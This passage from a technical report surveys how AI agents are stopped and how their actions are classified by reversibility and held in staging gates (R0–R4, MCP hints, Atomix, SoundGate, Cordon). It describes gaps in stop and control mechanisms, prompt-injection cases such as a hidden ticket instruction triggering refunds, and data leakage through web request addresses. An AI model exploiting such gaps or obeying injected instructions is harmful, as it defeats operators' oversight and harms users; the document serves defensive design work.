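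Reaching a safe state takes time and involves new actions. The drone has to choose a place to land and fly there, which it cannot do reliably if its position sensor has failed or the agent has sent it the wrong map. If a robot arm is pressing somebody against a wall, a slow return to its parking position is a poor response. It is better to stop a machine immediately if its movement is the danger, and to shut it down in a controlled way if it is holding up a load, flying or containing heat.

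Good design can reduce the conflict. A crane can have a backup battery that keeps its magnet on when the power is cut, and a robot arm can have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails. The operator can then cut the power without first working out what the machine is holding.

A safe ending also complicates what a harness should report. A drone that reports "stopped" and then spends 30 seconds landing would break Khan's rule against effects after a reported cancellation, even though it is right to land. It should report "landing" first and "stopped" only once it is on the ground.

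### Halting the model or halting the machine

Language models are sometimes too slow to control motors directly. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a model chooses a skill, such as picking up a cup, and a specialised controller carries out the movement. An operator therefore has at least two programs to stop.

Suppose a model has sent a robot arm ten movements of one second each, and the operator acts halfway through the third.

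| What the operator halts | What the arm does next |
|---|---|
| The language model | Finishes the third movement and makes the other seven, which takes 7.5 seconds |
| The queue of movements | Finishes the third movement, which takes half a second |
| The movement itself, through the local controller | Brakes immediately and stops partway |
| The power to the motors | Coasts or stops on its mechanical brakes, and may drop what it is holding |

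Halting only the model fails for the same reason that cutting off the planner failed in the Airlock smart-home experiment. In that experiment, another agent had already read the plan.

Robotics researchers are widening this gap because calling a large model before every small movement is slow and expensive. *ChunkAct* (Xu, Bao et al., 2026) lets a model launch a whole chain of actions with one call. The chain runs by itself and returns control to the model only if a step fails. On LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, this cut the average number of model calls per task from 24.2 to 8.3 and raised the success rate from 78.8% to 83.8%.

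The researchers also ran the chains with no language model, and the robot still completed 57.5% of the tasks. So if someone halted the model just after it launched a chain, the robot could still finish the task.

A four-legged robot in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) works in a similar way. The model sends a target to a local program that moves the robot. The model is not called again until the robot is within 15 cm and 15 degrees of the target and has almost stopped moving, so if the robot never gets there, the model sends no further command. A stop order sent to the model as text would have to wait until the movement was over, much as Yue's messages may have waited behind a running shell command.

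Software outside the model can check a movement before it begins. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeHarness* that a motion cannot be recalled once issued, unlike a plan, which can be revised freely. Their system checks each route against an obstacle's position before the robot arm moves. It also halts the arm and plans again if the arm gets closer to the obstacle than expected or becomes stuck.

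The test covered 32 simulated tasks, with 10 runs of each. With GPT-6 Astra and the added safeguards, the arm left the obstacle in place in 91.9% of runs. Without the safeguards, the same agent did so in only 34.4%, even though its instructions already forbade touching the obstacle. These figures reflect the planning and the route checks as well as the halt, so they do not show how well the halt works alone. The halt also responds to obstacles, not to an operator's command.

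### Where laboratories put the stop

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026) let an agent run an instrument that separates chemical samples and identifies what they contain. The agent chose the order of sample injections and looked for the conditions that produced the largest amount of an organic dye.

The researchers had several controls. Switching off "Agent execution" takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. "Stop" cancels the agent's current turn. "E-STOP" blocks new runs and keeps the agent from waking up until somebody releases it. None of these interrupts an injection that the instrument has already started. A separate service on the instrument's computer has an abort control.

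Letting a run finish is reasonable here, because the instrument is only measuring a tiny sample that people have already prepared. But this laboratory's "E-STOP" button does not brake anything or cut any power, so it does less than somebody used to factory machines would expect. The description of the button also does not mention runs waiting in the instrument's queue, which holds up to 20. If a full queue went ahead at 15 minutes a run, the time the researchers assumed in their simulations, the instrument would keep working for five hours.

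The experiment tested the checks before a run much more thoroughly than the stops. The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including an injection the agent tried to submit before a researcher had given permission. The agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher and submitted 13 samples in that time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody used "Stop" or "E-STOP" during the campaign.

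Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, connected an agent to a robot that mixes chemicals and pumps them through a reactor. Over five days and 23 experiments, the agent raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59%. The model starts a program that runs the experiments in the background and alerts the model when something needs attention, so ending the model's turn does not by itself end the program.

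The robot's own computer runs another service, which carries out queued experiments in order and rejects any request that does not fit the robot's current state. One such state is a hold set by an operator. A technician at the bench must also confirm that the right chemicals are in place before a campaign can begin. It is better to put a stop in this service than in the model, because the service tracks what the robot is doing. However, five days of successful chemistry do not test the hold, and an operator would still need to know whether it lets the current reaction finish.

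PhysKit, a system for physics laboratories described in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), separates the agent from the equipment even more clearly. The agent passes approved experiments to the laboratory's ordinary control program through files, and either program can crash and restart without losing information. This protects a long experiment from a software fault, but also means that killing the agent would presumably leave the current experiment running.

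PhysKit limits damage in advance. Before a campaign, the user and the agent set an allowed range for every instrument, with safety limits at levels the equipment can sustain rather than at its absolute maximum. A laser that stays on for an hour after the agent crashes should waste electricity but not burn out.

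## How can actions be sorted by whether they can be undone?

An operator could let an agent freely take any action that someone could undo, and require a person's approval for every other action. The harness would then have to classify each tool call as reversible or irreversible before running it. Database engineers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed.

### Gray's division of actions

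A database system groups related actions into a transaction, which it carries out or cancels as a whole. A bank transfer is a typical transaction, because taking $50 from one account without adding it to another would make the money vanish. If the system fails halfway through, it has to deal with the actions it has already taken. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides those actions as follows.

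| Kind | What happens if the system cancels the transaction | Gray's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The system can ignore the action | Work on a temporary file |
| Protected | The system can and must undo the action | An ordinary change to a database |
| Real | Nobody can undo the action | Operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wing |

Gray also required a cancelled transaction to leave no visible effects, so a system must perform its real actions last. A cash machine, for example, should release the money only after the bank has finished every check that might fail.

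Once a transaction has gone through, only another transaction can alter its effects. If a company underpays a worker, it makes a second payment for the difference. Gray calls this second payment a compensating transaction. Accountants had long corrected wrong entries the same way, by adding a new entry instead of erasing the old one.

This division is easy to apply to a cash machine because its programmers know what each action does. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may use hundreds of tools written by other people. The same tool may also read a file in one call and erase it in the next.

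### Five classes, from R0 to R4

The five-level scale that Waghmare and Sufi propose for agents' tool calls links each class to a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent's own account can put back exactly what was there | Act, then tell the user |
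| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit approval |

An action belongs to R1 only if the agent has a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it alone, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. An agent may be unable to reverse a change even when an audit log shows exactly what was changed.

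The classes describe what happens when a call succeeds as requested, so they don't cover a faulty tool that deletes a file while reading it.

A program assigns the class without asking a language model:

1. It looks up the tool in a registry, which gives the class of the tool's broadest effect. An unknown tool gets R4, unless a trusted server has supplied labels for it.
2. It compares the details of the call with a list of rules for narrower cases and applies the first rule that fits. If none fits, the class from the registry stands.
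3. It applies any exception the operator has documented for this setting, such as a copy that the harness saves before each edit.

If a call has several effects, the highest class counts. Five examples show how this works.

When an agent rewrites a paragraph in its user's private notes, the edit is R1 if the harness has saved a copy, the agent's account can write to the file, and nobody outside has seen the new version. It is not R0 because it changes something. If the harness fails to save the copy, the edit returns to its original class, which was R4 in the researchers' file tests. If a client can read the folder, the saved copy is not enough for R1, because the client may already have read the new version.

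Booking a hotel room that the agent can cancel for $20 is R2. Cancelling doesn't fully restore the user's earlier position, but the cost is small and known in advance. After the cancellation deadline, the same booking is at least R3, because only the hotel can decide whether to return the money.

An access change is R3 even if it looks easy to reverse. An agent can remove a colleague from a project with one call and add her back with another, but she may have missed a deadline in between. If the agent gives a stranger access to confidential files, R4 is the safer rating, because the stranger may copy them.

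An email to a customer is in class R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message later. An operator cannot use an exception to lower this class as long as the email discloses something to an outsider. If the agent saves the same text as a private draft, nobody has received it, and the agent can delete it.

A database tool that accepts SQL commands can read a table or erase it, so the class depends on the command. A simple read is R0, while a command that changes rows is R4 unless the harness has saved the old values. Lowering the class of every command that begins with "SELECT", the usual word for a read, is unsafe because such a command can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi recommend rules that recognise a narrow form of command known to be safe, instead of rules that look for dangerous words.

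Unknown tools start at R4 because giving a harmless tool too high a class only means a person has to approve something trivial, while giving a disk-wiping tool too low a class means the agent may wipe a disk without asking. A low default would also reward developers who leave out information about their tools.

### What MCP's hints leave out

A tool's developer can also label the tool. Since March 2025, MCP, the standard that connects AI applications to tools, has included four optional hints for this purpose. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the value an application should assume when a hint is missing.

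| Hint | Meaning | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Assume no |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite, not just add | Assume yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Assume no |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the internet | Assume yes |

These defaults are cautious for the same reason that R4 is the default for unknown tools. Applications must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious developer could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

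Even accurate hints don't show whether anyone can undo an action. MCP Blog (2026) explains that "destructive" means the opposite of "additive". Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer can correctly mark an email tool as non-destructive. Overwriting a file is destructive even if the harness has saved a copy.

The open-world hint can be too broad to help. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* marks all of the company's tools as open-world because they all contact its servers. A tool that corrects a spelling mistake in a customer's record would get the same mark as one that emails the customer.

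### Tiers computed from a tool's effects

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that computes a tool's label from the effects its code can have, such as changing files or contacting a website. Each type of effect has an "undo ceiling", the best recovery the harness can guarantee. A tool gets the weakest ceiling among its effects.

| Undo ceiling | Tier |
|---|---|
| The effect changes nothing | Jail |
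| The harness can restore what was there | Tame |
| The harness can restore the agent's own state, but others may have seen the effect | Feral |
| The harness cannot undo the effect | Wild |

A developer can label a tool as less reversible than its effects allow, but the harness will not start if a tool is labeled as more reversible. This is an advantage over MCP's hints, although it depends on L3M's developers having set the correct maximum reversibility for each effect.

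L3M can also reclassify a wild tool as tame based on its tokens, which are permissions that list what the tool may reach, such as certain websites or code repositories. If tokens limit all of a tool's effects, the tool is at most tame, even if the harness can't undo those effects. The agent can therefore publish code to an approved repository without asking, on the grounds that a person has already approved the destination.

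This rule saves people many approvals, but it makes "tame" a poor guide to whether an action can be undone. An agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file and publish the file to an approved repository. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M cannot then retrieve the key.

### When the user changes their mind

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions so that an agent can adapt when its user changes the task halfway through. An action can change nothing, be exactly reversible, be compensable or be irreversible. (They call an action that changes nothing "idempotent", although MCP's hint uses the word more loosely.)

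When the plan changes, their method looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that the agent cannot exactly reverse. The agent returns to the point just before that action, compensates for it and continues from there. In tests with a DeepSeek model, this wasted 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent started from scratch. Result quality was similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 on a five-point scale. The researchers simulated the tools and labelled them in advance, so the tests are evidence that labels are useful, but they don't cover how to label tools correctly.

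Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient has already received the information. Either view can be right, depending on the email. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't restore a patient's privacy after her diagnosis has gone to her employer. A program that can't distinguish between these emails should classify them all as R4.

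The next table applies the definitions to four actions.

| Action | R0–R4 | MCP hints | L3M | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a private file | R0 | Read-only | Jail | No change |
| Overwrite a private file after saving a copy | R1 | Destructive, not open-world | Tame | Reversible |
| Book a room that the agent can cancel for a fee | R2 | Open-world, not destructive | Wild, or tame if a token limits where it can book | Compensable |
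| Email a customer | R4 | Open-world, not destructive | Wild, or tame if a token limits the recipients | Compensable |

Only the R0–R4 labels distinguish the booking from the email. The other labels don't give an operator enough information to let the agent make cancellable bookings alone but have it ask before emailing customers.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) uses a simpler division, in which a file change counts as reversible only if the harness sends it through a buffer that can still cancel it. The harness can apply this rule from the route alone, without analysing the file or the command. The drawback is that a cancellable booking is classed as irreversible, just like a public post.

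### Searching for an undo at run time

A fixed label can be wrong in some situations. For example, a booking may be cancellable in general, but not on the day of the flight. To handle this, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that looks for a way to reverse each call just before the agent makes it.

For POLAR, a person writes a list of which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. POLAR combines this list with the current data to find a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. It cannot discover a remedy that the list's author didn't think of, and it doesn't run the sequence to check that it works.

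Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. For an exact reversal, the score is the author's confidence in that entry. For compensation, POLAR reduces the score by the share that the user would lose:

*score = confidence × (1 − loss)*

With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An irreversible step or one with an effect outside the system scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. A loss of 0.2 would lower the score in the example to 0.76, so POLAR would block the call.

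Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. Five of the six scored lower on the shop tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model 150 times from returning delivered goods, a normal customer request.

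The search may have contributed little even to the airline result. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals. The airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked almost every change, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Some of these agents apparently do better when a program stops them from changing anything. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown POLAR to be better than a simple blocker, and that a higher task score does not mean less harm.

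### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Most of them (333) only read, so they are in R0. Of the 203 that have some effect, 115 are in R4.

The researchers also converted MCP's hints into classes, assuming the servers were trustworthy. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the others R1. The class based on the hints differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, or about a quarter. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

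Some of these differences would change what an agent does. If a person has to approve everything from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry would add an approval requirement for 41 tools and remove it for 20. Ten of those 20 are classed as R4 in the registry but marked as read-only in their hints.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided because he had too little information about how they worked. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6.

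| Class in the registry | Tools in the registry | Tools reviewed | Matching ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 18, two of them left unrated | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |

The ratings mostly matched at the ends of the scale (58 of 68 for R0 and R4 together) but not in the middle (17 of 80 for R1, R2 and R3). R1 had the lowest agreement, with only 1 match among 31 tools. Sufi put the other 30 in higher classes. This matters because R1 is the only class in which an agent would change things without asking first. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions, such as whether someone outside might have seen the change.

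None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody has established the correct class for each tool. The registry is an AI-assisted draft, and the hints are the developers' own descriptions. When the two differ, either could be wrong. Sufi, a co-author, approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of his 148 ratings. In at least one case, the AI mistakenly proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option that writes a file.

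The classifier also gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules. The researchers derived those answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

To measure the labels' accuracy, somebody would have to run each tool, try to undo the result and see what was left. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few tools in their recovery experiments and found that their R1 label for a Git commit was wrong during an unfinished merge.

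### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

A scheme with imperfect labels could still be useful if it stopped more harmful actions or required fewer approvals. Waghmare and Sufi looked for both effects in recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some came from τ²-bench and the rest from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. In 1,209 of the runs, nobody tried to mislead the agent.

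The hidden instructions succeeded in 47 of the other 949 runs. In 29 of those, the researchers could identify the action responsible. They then worked out when different policies would have paused the agent to ask a person.

The main version of the scheme added a session-wide rule. After the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the operator has approved the destination. The rule covers even web requests that only read a page, because the page's address can itself carry data. For example, an agent could read a customer's phone number and then open a page whose address contains it, which would give the number to the website's owner.

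| Policy | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| R0–R4, treating web requests as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| R0–R4 with the full session rule | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with saved copies of private files | 29 | 1,903 |

The full five-class scheme paused 11 more harmful actions than asking before every change, and needed only nine more approvals. It caught all 11 because it treats web requests as a way to send data out. Without that rule, it did no better than a plain split between reading and writing. An operator could probably get most of the benefit by adding the rule to a simple read/write policy.

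The number of approval requests stayed almost the same, at about 1.6 per ordinary run. Saved copies removed only one request, because the ordinary runs contained only one file edit that qualified. An agent that mostly edits documents might benefit much more, but these recordings cannot show that.

The results also come from one fairly old model and 29 selected attacks. A recording continues regardless of what the policy would have done, so the replay shows where the agent would have paused, but not whether a person would have refused the action.

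### Cases that don't fit the classes

Like web requests, ordinary notifications can have irreversible effects that a harmless-looking label hides. Suppose an agent adds the wrong employee to a calendar entry called "Redundancy meeting". It can delete the entry, but the calendar has already emailed her. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change by whether somebody can undo the change itself, even if it also triggers a notification, so the calendar entry could count as restorable.

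The convention is reasonable because shared software sends notifications for almost everything, and counting them all would raise many trivial changes to R4. But it fails when the notification itself causes the harm, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. An operator could turn off notifications while an agent works, or treat any change that notifies someone outside the team as a message.

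The chance to undo an action can also expire. A deleted Railway volume, for example, can be restored only within 48 hours. R0–R4 lets the registry record such a time limit, while MCP's hints have no place for one. L3M's saved files have a limit too, because Git eventually deletes old data. An action should count as restorable only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake before the limit passes.

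Registry entries also go out of date. When Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API, any entry that listed volume deletion as irreversible became too strict. Removing the delay would be dangerous, because an agent relying on an outdated entry would continue to delete volumes without asking.

Steps that are reversible individually can be irreversible in combination. Many storage services keep earlier versions of files as long as a setting called versioning is on. If an agent turns versioning off and then overwrites a file, the old file is lost. Each call looks reversible by itself, because the agent can turn the setting back on and could normally recover an overwritten file.

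POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, so two steps that each score 0.95 still score 0.95 together, which leaves this problem unsolved. Checking for a saved copy immediately before each call helps, as Waghmare and Sufi require for their R1 exceptions. If versioning were off, the harness would find no copy, and the overwrite would return to its higher class.

Other actions are easy to reverse but do serious harm before they are reversed. Suppose an agent enters the wrong dose in a patient's record, and the hospital keeps every earlier version of the record. The hospital can restore the correct entry in seconds, but a nurse may already have given the wrong dose. R3 covers some cases of this kind, because it includes any change to physical equipment or to whether a service is available, but it would not necessarily cover an ordinary edit to a record.

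### Severity and permission

Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to be used alongside an assessment of how much harm an action could cause and a check that the agent has permission to take it. The cases above would be a strong objection if reversibility alone decided what an agent may do. Eisenach and colleagues similarly warn that L3M's tiers do not show whether an action is harmless.

The checks can give conflicting results. The wrong dose is reversible but dangerous, so a person should check the dose before the agent saves it. An email that reads "Thanks, see you at three" is irreversible but almost harmless, so a user might reasonably let the agent send such messages without approval. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to rename the user's files, the agent should refuse because the user never asked for it, even though the user could change the names back.

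POLAR's results in the shop suggest that a program that considers only reversibility can block legitimate actions. POLAR blocked returns whether or not the customer had asked for them. Checking for the customer's permission as well could have let the legitimate returns through.

Checking how severe an action is takes more work than checking whether it can be undone, because severity often depends on the content of the call. An operator can record once that an email tool's messages can't be unsent. But whether a particular email would do harm depends on what it says and who receives it, so a person or a program has to assess each email before it is sent.

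## How can an action be held so that a stop still prevents it?

A harness can queue an email instead of sending it immediately, so that a stop can discard the email before it is sent. The component that keeps the queue is called a staging gate. It needs a rule for when to release the email, and it works only if the agent has no other way to send email.

### Output that a system cannot take back

Engineers who build computers to survive failures faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Many of these computers save their state at intervals and return to the last saved state after a crash. Suppose a program saves its state at noon, prints a cheque at 12:01 and crashes at 12:02. It restarts from the noon state with no record of the cheque, so it may print a second one, perhaps for a different amount.

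Strom and Yemini dealt with this in 1985 in their work on recovery in distributed systems, and a 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues calls it the output commit problem. A system that may return to an earlier state must delay any output it cannot take back until it has saved enough to recover the state that produced the output. In the example, the program would save a record of its work before printing the cheque.

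A stop is harder to plan for than a crash, because a program can make sure that a crash won't make it lose track of a cheque but can't rule out that someone will object to the cheque. A gate that holds an AI agent's actions therefore needs another condition for releasing them. It can wait until the agent has finished a task, a person has approved the action, or enough time has passed without a stop.

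### The transactional outbox

Suppose a shop's program saves an order in its database and then emails the customer a confirmation. If it crashes in between, the customer gets no email. If it sends the email first, a crash can leave the customer with a confirmation of an order that doesn't exist.

Programmers solve this with a transactional outbox. The program saves the order and the text of the email in a single database transaction, so the database keeps both or neither. A separate program, called a relay, reads the waiting emails and sends them.

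A stop can cancel an email while it waits in an outbox, but a relay normally sends each email within moments. Stopping the agent does not stop the relay. If somebody kills an agent that has put 40 emails in the outbox, the relay will still send all 40. To prevent this, the stop also has to cancel the waiting emails or halt the relay.

### Atomix, step by step

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends the outbox to other actions an agent cannot take back, such as transfers and physical movements. Its software groups an agent's tool calls into transactions and handles each one in four steps.

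1. **Execute.** The agent calls its tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that records what the call reads and changes and assigns it an effect class. The class determines whether the tool runs now or later.
2. **Seal.** When no call in the group is still running, the orchestrator, the part of the harness that coordinates the work, closes the transaction. If a tool tries to add another effect after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
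3. **Check.** Atomix makes sure that earlier work on the same resources has finished and that nothing the agent read has changed since. A developer can add another check here, such as a limit on payments.
4. **Commit or abort.** Atomix either lets the waiting actions go or discards them.

| Effect class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserve a hotel room | The tool runs at once | The reservation becomes final | Atomix cancels the reservation |
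| Bufferable | Write a local file | The call waits | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible | Send an email | The call waits | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

The third step matters when several agents share the same data. Atomix numbers pieces of work in order and calls each number an epoch. Every resource has a frontier, which reaches a given number only when all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. A transaction with epoch *e* can commit only if:

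*frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed*

Suppose one agent is cancelling a hotel booking in epoch 7 while another, in epoch 8, prepares an email giving the guest directions to the hotel. The email has to wait until the booking's frontier reaches 8, which happens after the cancellation has finished. Because the booking has changed since the second agent read it, Atomix aborts that agent's transaction without sending the email.

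### A stop before and after commit

In Mohammadi and colleagues' main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately and gives the agent the companies' real replies. It holds the email and gives the agent only a notice that the email is queued.

If the user stops the agent before the transaction commits and the harness treats the stop as an abort, Atomix discards the unsent email and cancels the three reservations in reverse order, though the hotel may charge a cancellation fee. If the user stops the agent one second after the commit, the email has already been sent and Atomix treats the reservations as final. The user then has to cancel them one by one and write to whoever received the email.

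A developer would have to connect the stop button to the abort, because Mohammadi and colleagues designed aborts for events such as a failed tool or outdated data. Atomix also retries some aborted transactions, which would be wrong after a stop. If the user kills the whole process instead, the email stays unsent, but no program is left to cancel the reservations.

The time available for a stop depends on where the developer ends the transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend limiting each transaction to the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together. A transaction for one booking may commit within a second of its last tool call, so Atomix is better at catching errors that software can detect than errors a person has to notice.

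### Does the gate keep emails in?

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with a server that recorded every message it received. They ran 500 trials in which a problem should have prevented the email, 100 for each of five problems: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated data, a veto from the developer's own check, and a plan the agent had tried alongside others and then dropped.

| Method | Emails that got out, of 500 |
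|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Compensation alone failed because it tries to undo the email only after sending it. It held the email back only when the developer's check vetoed it. An agent returned to a saved state can send an email twice because it repeats steps it has already taken.

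An operator who looked only at completed work could miss this difference. In a separate test with customer-service tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly and the saved-state method 53%, but with only 30 tasks each, that gap is too small to show that either method is better.

Atomix let no unwanted emails out and, like all the other methods, still delivered the 500 that were supposed to go out. Two older methods did the same, so the result supports holding emails in general more than it supports Atomix in particular. One of the older methods splits an action into a trial step and a confirmation, as a card payment separates authorisation from capture. It needed about 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. None of the five causes was a person pressing stop, although a timeout is similar.

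### SoundGate

SoundGate, Khan's fix for the failures in agent frameworks, runs as a program outside the framework. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a fixed key for the action and whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if SoundGate replies "release". SoundGate follows four rules, which the table applies to a $90 refund that needs a manager's approval.

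| Rule | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Hold until decided | The refund waits for the manager, even while other parts of the run continue |
| Rejection cancels | If the manager rejects the refund, SoundGate refuses it every time the agent submits it again |
| No duplicate on replay | If the framework repeats the step after the refund has gone out, SoundGate refuses the second one |
| Fence on cancel | If somebody cancels the run, SoundGate drops the waiting refund and refuses any that a leftover worker thread submits |

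SoundGate checks for a cancelled run, then a duplicate, then an earlier rejection, before it considers whether the action needs approval. If approval isn't needed, SoundGate releases the action immediately, which leaves no extra time for a stop to prevent it.

The rule against duplicates depends on the key. A key such as "Refund for order 55" works well because it stays the same when the framework repeats the step. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate will treat a repeat as a new refund. If two different refunds share a key, SoundGate will refuse the second, which is inconvenient but visible.

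A held action can wait forever if nobody approves or rejects it. Khan therefore tested a small program that rejects an action after a deadline, set to half a second for the test. Approving the action after the deadline did not reverse the rejection.

SoundGate can also fail, and a tool that cannot reach it must do nothing. After Khan killed and restarted SoundGate, it still blocked actions from cancelled runs because it had saved the cancellations to disk. It does not save held actions, so the agent has to submit them again after a restart. This works well for a stop, because killing everything also clears the held actions.

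Khan then added SoundGate and repeated the 1,200 live runs. No actions took effect while an approval was pending, compared with 215 in the original runs. In another test, a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The refund went out during the approval pause in 121 of 400 runs without SoundGate and in none with it.

Both tests ended with a rejection, so neither tested a stop. Khan tested cancellation separately in all six frameworks. In each one, a tool kept running after the cancellation and requested permission to act, and SoundGate denied the request. The result was the same in five repetitions.

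These zeros are partly built in, because a tool that waits for permission and never gets it cannot act. They show that developers can connect SoundGate to real frameworks without changing the frameworks' code, but they don't measure how often a busy manager would reject the right refunds.

### Checking a whole task before anything leaves

Some mistakes can't be spotted by looking at any single action. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a Slack channel. Each step is routine, but the summary may reveal the key.

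*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds all of a task's outside effects in an outbox and checks them together at the end. If an agent summarizes logs that contain a secret key and then writes a message from the summary, Cordon records where the summary and the message came from, so it can block the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word. File changes go into a separate copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them but other programs can't.

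The researchers wrote 45 tasks, each of which led to a harmful effect when run without protection. Versions of existing defences, such as checks on single tool calls, stopped 14 of the effects in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Since every task was risky, this result doesn't show how often Cordon would block harmless work. On two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

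Cordon waits until the end of the task to release an email, which gives a person more time to stop it than Atomix's shorter transactions do. If an agent writes a bad email two minutes into a ten-minute task, the user has eight minutes to stop it. However, Cordon will release the email at the end if it breaks no rules and needs no approval, so somebody still has to notice it before then.

Killing Cordon does not cancel the task. Its outbox survives a crash, so unsent messages are still pending after a restart. If the crash comes just after the final check, Cordon can also finish applying the file changes when it restarts. A company would want this after a power cut, but it could surprise somebody who killed Cordon to stop the agent. That person should abort the transaction before restarting anything.

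### How long should an action wait?

The simplest gate holds every action for a fixed time, called the hold window, and releases it unless a stop arrives first. Gmail's Undo Send works this way.

The formula for escaped effects shows how long the window needs to be. Start the clock when the first unwanted email enters the queue. If the stop arrives before the hold window ends, nothing gets out. Otherwise:

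*released effects = rate × (time until the stop arrives − hold window)*

In the earlier example, an agent sends 2 unwanted emails a second, and the stop arrives after 26 seconds. If the gate holds each email for 10 seconds, the first leaves after 10 seconds, and 2 × (26 − 10) = 32 leave before the stop arrives. Some of the 32 may still be in transit then, but the gate can no longer hold them.

| Hold window | Emails released | Emails the stop can discard |
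|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 32 | 20 |
| 20 seconds | 12 | 40 |
| 30 seconds | 0 | 52 |

A 26-second window would be just long enough, and 30 seconds would leave a small margin. The stop must also clear the queue. If it only halts the agent, all 52 emails eventually go out, however long the window is.

The calculation assumes that the user can see the queue. If the user learns about the problem only when a recipient complains, the hold delays the complaint as much as it delays the email. With a 30-second hold, the first email leaves after 30 seconds and the stop arrives 26 seconds later. By then the gate has released 52 emails, the same number as without a hold. A gate should therefore show somebody the waiting emails or alert that person when the queue looks unusual.

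The hold also has to be long enough for slow reactions. If an agent sends two emails per second with a 30-second hold, and the user is making coffee and takes three minutes to stop it, 300 emails have already gone out. If the agent runs for eight hours while everybody is asleep, a stop at the end prevents only the last 60 of 57,600 emails.

A limit on the queue would help at night. Suppose the gate freezes whenever more than 20 emails are waiting. At 2 emails a second, this happens after about 10 seconds, before a 30-second hold releases anything. The emails then wait until somebody looks at them in the morning. Cordon similarly aborts a task that tries to delete too many files at once.

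### Paths around the gate

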